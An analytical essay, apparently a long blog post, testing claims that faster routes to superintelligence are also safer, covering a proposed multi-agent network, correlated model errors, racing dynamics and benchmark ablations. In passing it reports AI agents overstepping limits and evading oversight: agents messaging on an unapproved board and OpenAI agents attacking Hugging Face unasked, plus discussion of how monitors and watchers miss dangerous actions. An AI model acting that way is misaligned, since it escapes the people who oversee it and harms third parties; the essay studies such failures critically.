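A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write them for systems such as nuclear plants and railways. They break the main claim into smaller claims that together imply it, and give evidence for each. If a necessary claim is unsupported, so is the conclusion, however good the evidence for the other claims.

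Kaplan hasn't written one, but most of the parts are in his white paper. Arranged as a safety case, they look like this:

| Step | What Kaplan offers | Measured evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents act only through the network, which records what they do | A design rule | None |
| Auditors can recognise dangerous behaviour from the record | An analogy with human society | None |
| Rules and watching agents stop dangerous behaviour in time, even when people can't keep up | A stated feature of the design | None |
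| The values that people teach and vote for are good enough, and the agents follow them | Mass participation, voting and methods for resolving conflicts | None |
| The values stay good enough as the system evolves | Ways to update them, but no guarantee | None |
| The network becomes superintelligent | The record in stock forecasting | Indirect, and from people rather than AI agents |

The last step, which is about capability, belongs in the table because a network that was safe but not superintelligent would not be a safe route to superintelligence.

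The argument needs all of the first five steps to hold, however plausible each may sound. A reader who gave each step an independent 80% chance would have only 33% confidence in all five together. Kaplan's admission concerns the fifth step, and it is a large one, because he defines the alignment problem as whether the system's goals will *remain* aligned once it is far smarter than people.

### What readable messages reveal

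The white paper's best argument is its analogy with society. People can't read each other's minds, yet they live together fairly safely because they can see what others do and have laws about it. Kaplan thinks the same could work for AI agents, which could each be a black box as long as their joint problem-solving was open to audit.

Logs are useful. If an agent has to request permission to spend money, the network can block the request, and investigators can later find out which agent made it. In *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo (2020) also suggests that a collective might be easier to interpret than a single AGI, though he sees difficulties in fine-tuning a collective.

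But a readable message shows what an agent says, and the agent's reasons may be different. Suppose an agent recommends a supplier and gives price as the reason. The auditor can check the price, but can't tell from the message whether the agent would have recommended a cheaper competitor. (Whether a model's written reasoning reflects what actually drives its answers is a separate research question, which a later section covers.)

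A dangerous project can also consist of harmless-looking parts. If ten agents each order one ordinary chemical, each message can look innocent, and the auditor has to recognise what the chemicals make together. Agents may also find channels that the log doesn't cover. According to the evaluation organisation METR, OpenAI agents did this in July 2026, when they exchanged messages on a board that nobody had approved.

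The analogy also leaves out some reasons society is safe. People have roughly similar abilities and fear punishment, and a would-be criminal usually has trouble finding a million others who want the same thing at the same time. Agents built on the same language model might share the same flaw, and some might be far more capable than anyone trying to police them.

If a million agents each sent one message a second, the log would grow by 86.4 billion messages a day. A person who read one message every ten seconds for eight hours a day would read 2,880, so reading everything would take 30 million full-time auditors. In practice, people would read a tiny sample, and AI would have to read the rest.

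### Addressing a problem and solving it

Near the end of the white paper, Kaplan writes that his design is the safest because it "addresses" the three main safety problems. That doesn't show how much of each problem the design solves. Seat belts address deaths in car crashes, but someone has to compare deaths with and without them to find out how many they prevent.

Kaplan addresses the transparency problem partly by setting a more modest goal. The original problem was that nobody can understand or predict what a language model will do. His network still contains many such models, and he offers transparency about their interactions rather than about the models themselves. This may be more practical, but an agent that can be tricked into explaining how to make a bioweapon can still be tricked after it joins a network, unless something in the network catches the answer.

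Whether the network can catch it depends on the kind of rule needed. A symbolic program can enforce "no agent may spend more than $1,000 without human approval" by comparing two numbers. It can't enforce "no agent may deceive a user" in the same way, because it first has to decide whether a message in ordinary language is deceptive. The obvious tool for that judgment is another language model, but then the rule is readable while its application depends on a black box. Many of the safety rules people care about most require this kind of judgment.

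The white paper's account of voting has similar gaps. It mentions methods for resolving conflicts between people's values but doesn't explain them. If agents vote too, someone who runs ten million agents might get ten million votes unless the network ties each vote to a different real person. A majority can also vote for something terrible, which is one reason democracies have constitutions and courts.

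The longer design documents may contain good answers to all of this, but only on paper, as with every proposal at this stage, including those from much larger organisations. Going from "addresses" to "safest" would still need a comparison with other designs, which Kaplan doesn't provide. Some of his criticism of how companies currently train their models is reasonable, but a flaw in one method doesn't show that an untested alternative is safer.

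### When people can no longer keep pace

Kaplan claims that his design stays safe however fast the system thinks, even when people can't follow it. This is the most important claim in the argument, because a superintelligence that people could supervise in detail would be much easier to keep safe. If agents thought a thousand times faster than people, they would have the equivalent of almost six weeks to carry on while people spent an hour discussing a suspicious log entry.

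In his white paper, Kaplan criticises Anthropic's "Constitutional AI", in which one model applies written principles to another, for making AI responsible for AI safety, and writes that a reader who finds this uncomfortable is "not alone". But his own design also makes AI responsible for AI safety once people fall behind. He said on Conversations with Zena, my AI Colleague, that people can keep up for perhaps the next few years, and that afterwards agents can act as checks on each other.

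He could reply that his network would have many watchers with different owners and values, whereas a company typically relies on its own models. How much that difference helps depends on whether the watchers make different mistakes.

If three watchers each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of dangerous actions get past all three. But if half of each watcher's misses are actions that every watcher misses, slightly more than 5% get past all three, and adding more watchers can't bring the figure below 5%.

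### Whether a group always outperforms its members

The same question of independence affects Kaplan's claim that the network will always be more intelligent than any of its components.

A network can do about as well as its best member by forwarding each question to that member and returning the answer, though this adds delay and expense. The network needs a way to identify which member is best for each question, and forwarding a question only matches that member's performance on it.

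Averaging forecasts doesn't guarantee beating the best forecaster either. The error of an average can't exceed the average error, but it can easily exceed the smallest one. If a share will close at $100 and two people forecast $100 and $120, their average forecast is $110. It is off by $10, which equals the average of their errors, while the better forecaster was exactly right. Kaplan's 2001 test didn't settle whether a crowd can beat its best member, because it compared the crowd with stock market indices instead.

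#### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic mathematical case for groups is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers. Each is right with the same probability *p*, and their errors are independent. For 101 voters, the chance that the majority is right is the chance that at least 51 of them are right:

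*P* = Σ (from *k* = 51 to 101) C(101, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(101 − *k*)

Here C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of 101. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as more voters are added. Kaplan hopes to exploit this gain in accuracy over individual voters.

If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the same formula gives the majority about a 2% chance of being right. A majority vote amplifies whatever tendency the voters have, so when most of them share a misconception, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

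Independence matters just as much. Suppose that the 101 voters copy their answer from the same textbook, which is right 60% of the time, on half of all questions and answer independently on the other half. The majority is then right about 79% of the time. Even an infinite number of voters would reach only 80%, which is worse than a single model that is right 85% of the time.

The network could give a better model more votes. For independent voters with known accuracy *p*, the best weight is proportional to the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so a model that is right 99% of the time should get about 11 times the weight of one that is right 60% of the time. Kaplan's forecasting software similarly favoured people with good records, but such records are often unavailable for new or open-ended problems.

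#### Correlated errors between language models

Language models are likely to make similar mistakes because their developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, examined this in more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong options, two models choosing among those options at random would agree a third of the time.

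Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. If this continues, replacing a network's agents with stronger ones will improve the individual agents but reduce the benefit of having many of them.

Some of the agreement may come from misleading questions or wrong answers in the key. Kaplan also wants owners to customise their agents, which might make the errors more diverse. Someone could test this with existing models by customising a few hundred agents and checking how often they fail on the same questions.

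#### When several agents beat one

Besides voting, real multi-agent systems divide up work, check each other and hold discussions, which sometimes helps a great deal. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic reported that a Claude Opus 4 agent leading several agents that ran the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent on an internal test of research tasks. This favours Kaplan's view, because a group that included weaker models easily beat the strongest model working alone. However, the group also used far more computing power. Anthropic said its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as ordinary chats, while single agents used about four times as many.

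*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) made a fairer comparison by giving single agents and groups the same tools and the same token budgets. It covered 180 combinations of model, task and team structure, with models from three families and tasks from four benchmarks. The results varied enormously:

| Type of task | Result compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis, which agents can split into parallel parts | About 81% better with a central coordinator |
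| Finding information on the web | 9.2% better when agents talked directly to each other, 0.2% better with a central coordinator |
| Planning in which each step depends on the last | 39% to 70% worse with every kind of team |

The paper also found that adding agents tended to help little or do harm once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. That is a problem for a network whose advantage is supposed to last however good its components become. Agents that worked separately and unchecked amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold under a central coordinator. Kaplan could cite this as support for rules and checks, although a central coordinator isn't an obvious fit for a democratic network.

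*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) tested almost exactly the premise that a group outperforms its best member. It let teams of language models organise themselves and discuss problems freely, then compared each team with its strongest member. The teams consistently did worse, by up to 37.6%, even when the experimenters told them who the expert was. The models could identify the expert but tended to compromise between expert and inexpert opinions, and larger teams compromised more. Compromising also made the teams more resistant to members who tried to mislead them. So compromise among its members might make a network somewhat safer but less capable.

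These experiments used small teams, not millions of agents, and an untested architecture might do better. But "always" makes the premise very strong, and it already fails for planning tasks with teams of ordinary size. A more defensible claim is that a well-designed network can outperform its members on tasks that divide into parts, especially when someone can easily check the answers.

### What a patent, a paper and a prototype would each add

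If the US patent office grants Kaplan's applications, an examiner will have judged the claimed inventions new, non-obvious, useful, and described well enough for a skilled person to make them. The patents would give iQ Company legal rights and establish who had the idea when. Examiners don't normally build an invention or compare its speed and safety with those of rivals, so the patents would barely change the probability that the network is the fastest or safest route. But they would make the details public, and so easier for others to criticise.

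Peer review of a design paper adds the judgment of people who know the field, though they are still judging predictions about a system. Reviewers may notice that a mechanism contradicts itself or that someone has already tried it, so a design that survives review is more likely to work than an unreviewed one. How much more likely depends on how thorough the review was and whether any of the reviewers were inclined to attack the proposal.

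A working prototype would add the first direct evidence, and it could be quite small. A hundred customised agents and twenty people could work on several hundred problems with known answers, competing against the network's best single model with the same computing budget. The experimenters could secretly instruct five of the agents to pursue a harmful goal and count how often the others caught them. They could then speed up the agents until people had time to read only 1% of the messages, and see whether the detection rate fell.

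Success wouldn't prove that the network would be safe as a superintelligence, because agents that can't outwit their watchers at today's level of capability might be able to later. But it would add numbers to a table column that is now almost empty, and a failure would show which part of the design to fix.

Such a test should also be cheap by the standards of AI research. Kaplan argues that his approach would be fast because the necessary models already exist, and if he is right, a small version wouldn't need a new data centre. A small consulting firm may not have the partners and money to build a full network, so its absence isn't very surprising. It is harder to explain why iQ Company has published no small test more than two years after the white paper, when Kaplan ran one on stock prices in 2001 with 63 volunteers and a website.

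## Arguments that the faster route is also the safer one

Kaplan's claim rests on one untested design, but other developers have argued more generally that speed and safety go together. If they are right, a claim like Kaplan's starts out far more plausible, as the earlier example of ten routes showed.

### Starting early to avoid a sudden jump

Altman's argument from 2023 is about timing. The passage in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* turns on a "compute overhang", which is computing power that already exists but that developers aren't yet using for their most advanced AI. In steps, the argument runs:

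1. The sooner AGI arrives, the less spare computing power there will be for it to use.
2. With less to use, AI will progress more slowly from AGI to much more powerful systems.
3. A slower rise gives people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment, and to adapt.
4. So AGI is safer if it arrives soon.

If the computing power available to the largest AI system doubles every year, a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 years. But if data centres already hold ten times the computing power the first AGI needs when it appears, its developer could make the same increase in the few weeks it takes to reassign the chips.

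The conclusion also requires time after AGI arrives to be more useful for safety research than time before. Suppose hurrying brings AGI forward by two years and makes the later rise to superintelligence six months longer. Safety researchers lose 24 months before AGI and gain 6 after it, so they break even only if a month with an AGI to study is worth four months without one. That could well be true. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying the alignment of that period's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

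The argument depends most on its first premise, that computing power accumulates while AI researchers wait. A commenter on the forum copy pointed out that AGI could take ten more years in two ways. Developers might stop work for ten years while chips improved, then build AGI almost immediately, or they might work throughout, using each new chip as it arrived. Only the first creates a large overhang. Altman's argument is therefore a good objection to banning AI research while chip production continues, but a much weaker reason to hurry when nobody has stopped research.

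OpenAI has also been adding to the supply of chips. Another commenter objected that Altman was raising money for chip manufacturing, which was odd if he was worried about an overhang. Later, AIgazine's *OpenAI's $1.4T plan racing toward automated research by 2028* reported that the company planned more than $1.4 trillion of infrastructure. Even if OpenAI uses the chips as soon as it gets them, there could still be an overhang, because a developer can reassign chips that are serving customers. If a developer's largest system uses a tenth of its chips when AGI arrives, the developer has a tenfold overhang even though every chip is in use.

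One way to check the premise is to measure, when AGI arrives, how much more computing power its developer could give it within a month. If the developer could give it many times more, an early start will have failed to prevent the overhang.

The second premise has a different problem. AI can also improve through better algorithms, without extra chips. Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its own successors. If he is right, progress has sped up for a reason Altman's argument leaves out.

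Altman argued for moving fast only part of the way. In the same post, OpenAI said that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures", and that the most advanced projects might at some point have to limit the growth of their computing power. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* later raised the possibility that the whole field would slow down as it approached systems that could improve themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared this attitude to that of an oil company that keeps pumping while it plans to do an amazing job on climate change at some indefinite later date.

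That date may have come, since Altman said in September 2026 that he agreed with Amodei on the need to "pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. By Altman's own reasoning, hurrying earlier was worthwhile only if developers now go slowly.

### Keeping people in the research loop

Weston and Foerster give a different reason for expecting speed and safety to coincide:

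1. AI is not yet mature enough to improve itself without people.
2. People and AI are good at different things, so together they will find the next big research advances sooner than AI would alone.
3. People who take part in every step can steer the research and notice when an AI's goals are going wrong.
4. So joint research is both faster and safer than AI that improves itself.

Weston and Foerster's evidence for the second premise is a list of past advances that combined new data with new methods, such as the image collection ImageNet with the neural network AlexNet. Researchers tried many approaches that failed before each advance, and Weston and Foerster infer that anything that makes research easier will speed up the next one. This is reasonable, but it supports automated research just as well as joint research, and their paper contains no experiment that compares the two.

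*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a small informal test of the first premise. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system builds a better one, which builds a better one still, and so on. With a single prompt that gave no details, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist and game theorist, got a commercial AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch. When he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several, apparently with some success. The resulting model was poor, as one would expect given an ordinary user's limited computing power. The test shows that AI can carry out many of the steps without help, but not that it can have the radically new ideas that Weston and Foerster are looking for.

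The premise also holds only for a time, because Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 90 for the AI's work and 10 for people's. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the project takes about 11 days, and people's work takes up more than nine-tenths of that. A rival whose AI could do the people's share at the same speed would finish in one day. Keeping people involved might still be safer then, but it would no longer be faster. If an AI system working alone made as many verified advances as a mixed team, in the same time and with the same computing power, that would refute the claim about speed.

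The claim about safety depends on whether people understand what they are approving. Conitzer gives the example of a judge deciding whether to grant bail after software has labelled the defendant "high-risk". He doubts that the judge will ever overrule the software, and thinks people would find it even harder to resist a superhuman AI arguing for a more capable successor. At the extreme, he says, asking people for guidance might be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey, when the dog can only give useful preferences about things like dinner.

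Weston and Foerster have a better case for the near future. They point out that some present harms occur because models aren't capable enough. For example, people can talk a model out of its safeguards ("jailbreak" it) partly because the model doesn't recognise what they are doing. A more capable model might recognise it, and working with people might help the model find a fix. For faults of this kind, the same work could improve both capability and safety.

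### Leading the field in order to influence it

Anthropic has a third argument, which it uses to explain why a company worried about AI should build it at all. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that people used to talk about AI risk as if building AI were a roll of the dice with fixed odds. He thinks the odds depend on how developers build it. His case goes roughly like this:

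1. Careful methods and safeguards can greatly reduce the risk.
2. Other companies copy them, especially from a company at the frontier.
3. The copying reduces the risk by more than the company increases it by speeding up the race.
4. So the world is safer with a careful company at the frontier than without one.

Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", and says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He adds that it works to some extent even for a company that isn't in the lead. So the argument justifies less speed than it might seem to. (It offers nothing to Safe Superintelligence Inc., since nobody can copy methods that the company keeps secret.)

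The argument depends mainly on the third premise, and Amodei acknowledges the problem when he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Nobody has measured either effect, but suppose a careful company's example cuts everyone's risk by 20%, while its presence speeds up the race and raises everyone's risk by 25%. The two effects would cancel (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and the company would leave the overall risk unchanged.

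There is some evidence that other companies copy Anthropic. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that once a few have done so, other companies almost always take an interest. He has an obvious stake in this account, and a company can take an interest in a practice without adopting it. A better example is his promise in September 2026 to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to Anthropic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman soon committed OpenAI to letting evaluators in as well. The same promise from the head of a minor laboratory would probably have had less effect. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to act that month, since its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

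In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Anthropic is running two races, one towards good practices and one towards superintelligence, and drawing other companies into both. He considers this a bad trade because the good practices are still woefully inadequate. The dates on which rivals adopt new practices and release new models could help settle the matter. If rivals respond to Anthropic's releases by speeding up their own, but copy only the safety practices that are easy to adopt, the third premise is probably false.

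People at the leading companies also say they need the most capable models to study them. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, and Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This seems right, but it is a reason to have access to such models, not necessarily to build them. The evaluators Amodei is inviting in will be able to study Anthropic's models without training their own.

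### A network that outruns its copies

Goertzel needs speed for a different purpose. He argues that his ownerless network will be safe if it improves faster than anyone who breaks away from it. The network's AI software, Hyperon, also includes programs that evolve by trial and error, and blockchain-based software called ASI Chain would coordinate it across many computers. The core of his case is:

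1. AGI won't need giant data centres, so governments won't be able to find and restrict it.
2. It will therefore spread, and the choice is between safer and more dangerous ways of spreading.
3. People can inspect a Hyperon network's reasoning, which they can't do with an ordinary language model.
4. As more people and machines join, the network improves faster than any copy that a breakaway group could run.
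5. So an open network of this kind is the best protection against catastrophe.

The first premise is partly self-fulfilling. Goertzel writes that in the world his architecture "brings about", this control point no longer exists. Governments will still be able to monitor giant data centres if Hyperon fails and AGI does need them, but if Hyperon succeeds, he will have helped to remove one of the few ways of enforcing a slowdown. He could answer that somebody else would soon discover how to do without such data centres, but so far scale has mattered a great deal.

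The fourth premise, which Goertzel calls "lead-scaling", is the one that links speed to safety. He argues that a defector could copy the code but not the network's members, their reputations or their constantly updated shared knowledge, though he gives no measurements. The experiments on groups of agents described earlier are weak evidence against the premise, since adding agents often helped little or made results worse. A direct test would be to give a small team a copy of the whole system and some rented computers, then see how far the team fell behind the network over a year. If the team kept up, the premise would be false.

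Even a growing lead over a stolen copy might not be enough to prevent harm. Suppose the network's capability triples every year while the copy's only doubles. The copy would take more than five and a half years to fall to a tenth of the network's level, and by then it would be about 50 times as capable as on the day of the theft. The risk of the bioweapon attack that Goertzel worries about depends on how capable the copy is, not on how far it trails the network. He also concedes that a state might rebuild the network's advantages, and that nobody has solved the problem of rich participants capturing the network's governance.

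### What caution costs

These arguments have to overcome the objection that safety work takes time and effort a developer could spend on getting ahead. Anthropic, for example, recently postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from teams that train and run its models. More than 100 others are to follow.

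Finding mistakes also takes time. Suppose a new model has 16 serious flaws and testers find and fix half of the remaining ones each month. Releasing the model after one month leaves eight flaws in place, while releasing it after four months leaves one. Customers will complain about some flaws, which gives even a hasty developer a reason to fix them. They are less likely to notice flaws that appear only when a model has a rare chance to do serious damage, so speed and safety conflict most over those flaws.

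In his September essay, Amodei argues for slowing down, citing the acceleration in AI research and the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment.

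His case depends on researchers being able to use the extra time to make AI safer. He gives good reasons to think current models are worth studying, but doesn't estimate how quickly the risk would fall. If models misbehaved just as often after a year of slower progress, in situations their developers hadn't trained them for, it would be hard to argue that a second year would help. Some critics already think a slowdown isn't enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

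In November Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable model to improve the next generation. If a generation takes six months and nothing else can proceed during the wait, the rule lengthens the cycle by a third to a half. If AI shortens a generation to one month, a 90-day wait quadruples the cycle. The rule would therefore slow development far more during a runaway acceleration than at today's pace, which is presumably the intention. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself.

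Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues would accept a different drawback, which is that their AI wouldn't act. The Scientist AI proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* would have one part that forms theories about the world and another that uses them to answer questions and give probabilities for its answers. Bengio and his colleagues think it could speed up science, but many customers want an AI that does the work, not one that estimates what would happen if somebody did it.

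They also suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail that would estimate how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk was too high. But if an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of them, people have 100 false alarms a day to deal with.

The proposal assumes that a system trained only to explain and predict won't develop goals of its own, even when it is extremely capable. The paper argues for this but can't yet demonstrate it for systems that capable. Researchers could look for a counterexample by testing whether such a system ever distorts the probabilities it reports to influence what people do. Even if it never did, someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer.

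### Whether anyone can call self-improvement safe

Recursive, a start-up devoted to recursive self-improvement, describes its goal as "safe, self-improving superintelligence". Conitzer thinks nobody is yet in a position to use the word "safe" here. In October 2026, at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, he joined a working group that had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead. The suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes.

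He attributes this range to participants imagining different outcomes. Some expected a much stronger version of today's AI that remained mostly digital. Others pictured AI that ran factories and robots but still reasoned in ways people could follow, and others pictured AI that understood the world in terms people couldn't grasp. Better cybersecurity would help a lot with the first and perhaps not at all with the last.

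Some researchers hope to have AI do the alignment research, which would let safety keep pace with capability. Conitzer supports getting help from AI, but he points out that if people hand over the work completely, their last alignment task is to build the AI that takes it over. They would have to get that right without knowing which outcome they were preparing for. The case for his scepticism would be much weaker if independent groups could usually predict the results of smaller self-improvement experiments.

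### When each developer expects the other to go ahead

A developer can accept these worries and still say that a competitor will build superintelligence anyway. Conitzer analyses this reasoning with a game in which two developers each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A developer gains a benefit of 1 from starting its own process and nothing from its competitor's. Each process also does expected damage *r* to both developers. In one version of the game the damage adds up. In the other, a second process adds no danger, because either both would end in catastrophe or neither would.

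| Who starts | Your payoff if the damage adds up | Your payoff if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Both of you | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| Only you | 1 − *r* | 1 − *r* |
| Only the other developer | −*r* | −*r* |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If the damage adds up, starting changes a developer's payoff by 1 − *r* whatever the other developer does, so a self-interested developer starts whenever *r* is below 1. When *r* is below 1/2, both developers gain. When *r* is 3/4, both still start, and each ends up with −1/2 instead of the 0 they would have had if neither had started. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. When *r* is above 1, neither has a reason to start.

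If the damage is the same whether one developer starts or both do, and *r* is 3/2, a developer's best choice depends on what the other does. Starting gets it −1/2 either way. Holding back gets it 0 if the other also holds back and −3/2 if the other starts. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Both developers want the outcome in which neither starts, but each will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same. Without that trust, "They will do it anyway" can be a sound reason for each to start, even though both will regret it.

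The difference matters for any agreement to slow down. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each developer gains by cheating even when the other keeps its word, so the agreement needs penalties. In the Stag Hunt, neither wants to cheat if it can see that the other isn't, so inspections might be enough. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two versions. Evidence that failures at different companies come from a shared flaw in their methods would favour the Stag Hunt, while evidence of unrelated mistakes would favour the Prisoner's Dilemma version, in which damage adds up.

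In the game, Anthropic's argument also holds only under certain conditions. Suppose damage adds up across developers, and a careful developer would cause expected damage of 0.5 and a careless one 1.5. If the careful developer joins in and the careless one doesn't change, the total rises from 1.5 to 2. The careful developer makes the world safer only if it displaces its competitor, or if its example leads the competitor to cut its own damage by more than a third.

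Governments are playing a similar game, and so far they show little trust. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei himself insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and supports restricting sales of advanced chips to them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good. That could settle the game between American companies, but not the one between countries.

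## Experiments that test claims of speed

Most of these arguments assume that one way of building AI is faster than another. Researchers can test that, at least on a small scale, by running two methods on the same task and comparing the computing time each needs to reach the same result. If the established method takes 300 hours to reach a certain score and the new one takes 200, the new one is 1.5 times as fast.

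The arithmetic is easy, but the answer depends heavily on how the researchers set up the comparison. A fair test needs:

- Equal computing budgets. A method that uses ten times the computing power may win for that reason alone. (The experiments on groups of agents described earlier gave a much more mixed picture once single agents had the same budget.)
- Equally tuned rivals. Every training method has settings that somebody has to choose, and inventors tend to put more work into choosing them for their own method.
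- Tasks the system hasn't seen. Otherwise a high score may come from memorised answers.
- An ablation, which is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system and leaves the rest alone. If a system has four new parts, its overall score doesn't show which of them helped.
- Results at more than one scale. Small models are cheap to test, but a claim about superintelligence concerns very large ones.

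When outsiders have added what a developer's own test left out, the advantage has sometimes shrunk and sometimes turned out to come from something other than the advertised idea.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2025) introduced a small neural network, HRM, modelled on the brain. Most of the researchers worked at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. HRM had 27 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, whereas large language models have billions. The researchers presented it as a potentially "transformative advancement toward universal computation and general-purpose reasoning systems".

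HRM's best-known result was on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3%, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7. It also solved nearly all of a set of very hard Sudokus, on which the language models scored zero.

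HRM works on a puzzle as follows:

1. A fast module takes several steps of computation while a slow module holds its own state fixed.
2. The slow module updates once, using what the fast module has produced, and the fast module starts again from there.
3. After a few of these cycles, the network proposes an answer.
4. Another component decides whether to stop or to send the network's internal state through the whole process again.

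Wang and colleagues emphasised the first two steps, which give the model its name. To test these steps, they trained an ordinary transformer (the design behind most language models) on the same data. HRM scored more than twice as high. But the transformer lacked the fourth step as well as the first two, so the comparison couldn't show which difference had raised the score.

#### The re-run

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, checked the result by testing HRM on 100 puzzles that aren't available online. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32%, at a cost of $148.50. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%, or two or three puzzles out of 120, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress.

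The original score of about 41% could still be right, even though HRM scored 32% on the hidden puzzles. ARC Prize had not matched the public and hidden puzzles for difficulty, and with only 100 puzzles the margin of error is about nine points either way. ARC Prize would have expected 10% or less if HRM had merely been fitted to the public puzzles, and it called 32% impressive for such a small model. Sapient deserves credit for publishing code that others could run.

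#### The ablation

ARC Prize then changed parts of the system separately and measured the effect on the public puzzles:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of the same size in place of the two modules | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Two passes through the outer loop during training instead of one | 13 points better |
| Eight passes instead of one | Score doubled |
| Training only on examples from the 400 puzzles in the test | 31%, down from 41% |
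| 30 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Within 4% of the best performance |

The hierarchy that gave the paper its name contributed little. Most of the gain came from the outer loop (the fourth step above), which the paper documented much less fully. The hierarchy's small advantage may itself be overstated, because ARC Prize hadn't tuned the transformer's settings and HRM used more computing power than the transformer.

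The fourth row of the table shows another limit. HRM trained on the example pairs from the same puzzles it was later tested on. This was fair, because it never saw the answers it had to produce. But HRM receives only a grid and an identification number for the puzzle, so it has to learn during training which rule goes with which number. It is far from general-purpose reasoning, because someone who invented a new puzzle would have to train the model again before it could attempt it.

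The ablation was also useful to people who wanted to build on HRM. A few months later, Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced the two modules with a single tiny network that repeatedly revises its answer. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that this Tiny Recursive Model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 with about a quarter of HRM's parameters. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) cites later analyses that also suggest most of HRM's gains came from repetition rather than hierarchy. Progress on ARC-AGI-2, the harder benchmark, has been slow. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) found that the Tiny Recursive Model was still the best of the small repeating networks it tested on that benchmark, at 7.8%.

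The Tiny Recursive Model also needs an ablation. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) point out that the original work left unclear how much of the score came from the model's design, extra computing at test time, or assumptions that suit these particular puzzles.

An ablation shows how a particular system performs when one part is missing. In *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners*, the full model scored 59.1% on a smaller set of puzzles, and seven ablations each lowered that score by between 2.7 and 32.9 points. The losses add up to 68.5 points, which is more than the full model's score. The parts evidently depend on each other, so the score can't be divided into a share for each. The same part might also contribute more or less in another system.

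### Training methods that promised to be twice as fast

HRM's supporters had credited the wrong part of the system. Researchers can also credit a new method with a gain they could have gotten by adjusting the old one.

An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. The standard one for language models is AdamW. Since the first stage of training can account for over 95% of the total training cost, a faster optimizer could save a lot of money, and researchers have proposed many. Most of the claimed speedups over AdamW are between 1.4 and 2 times, and one is threefold.

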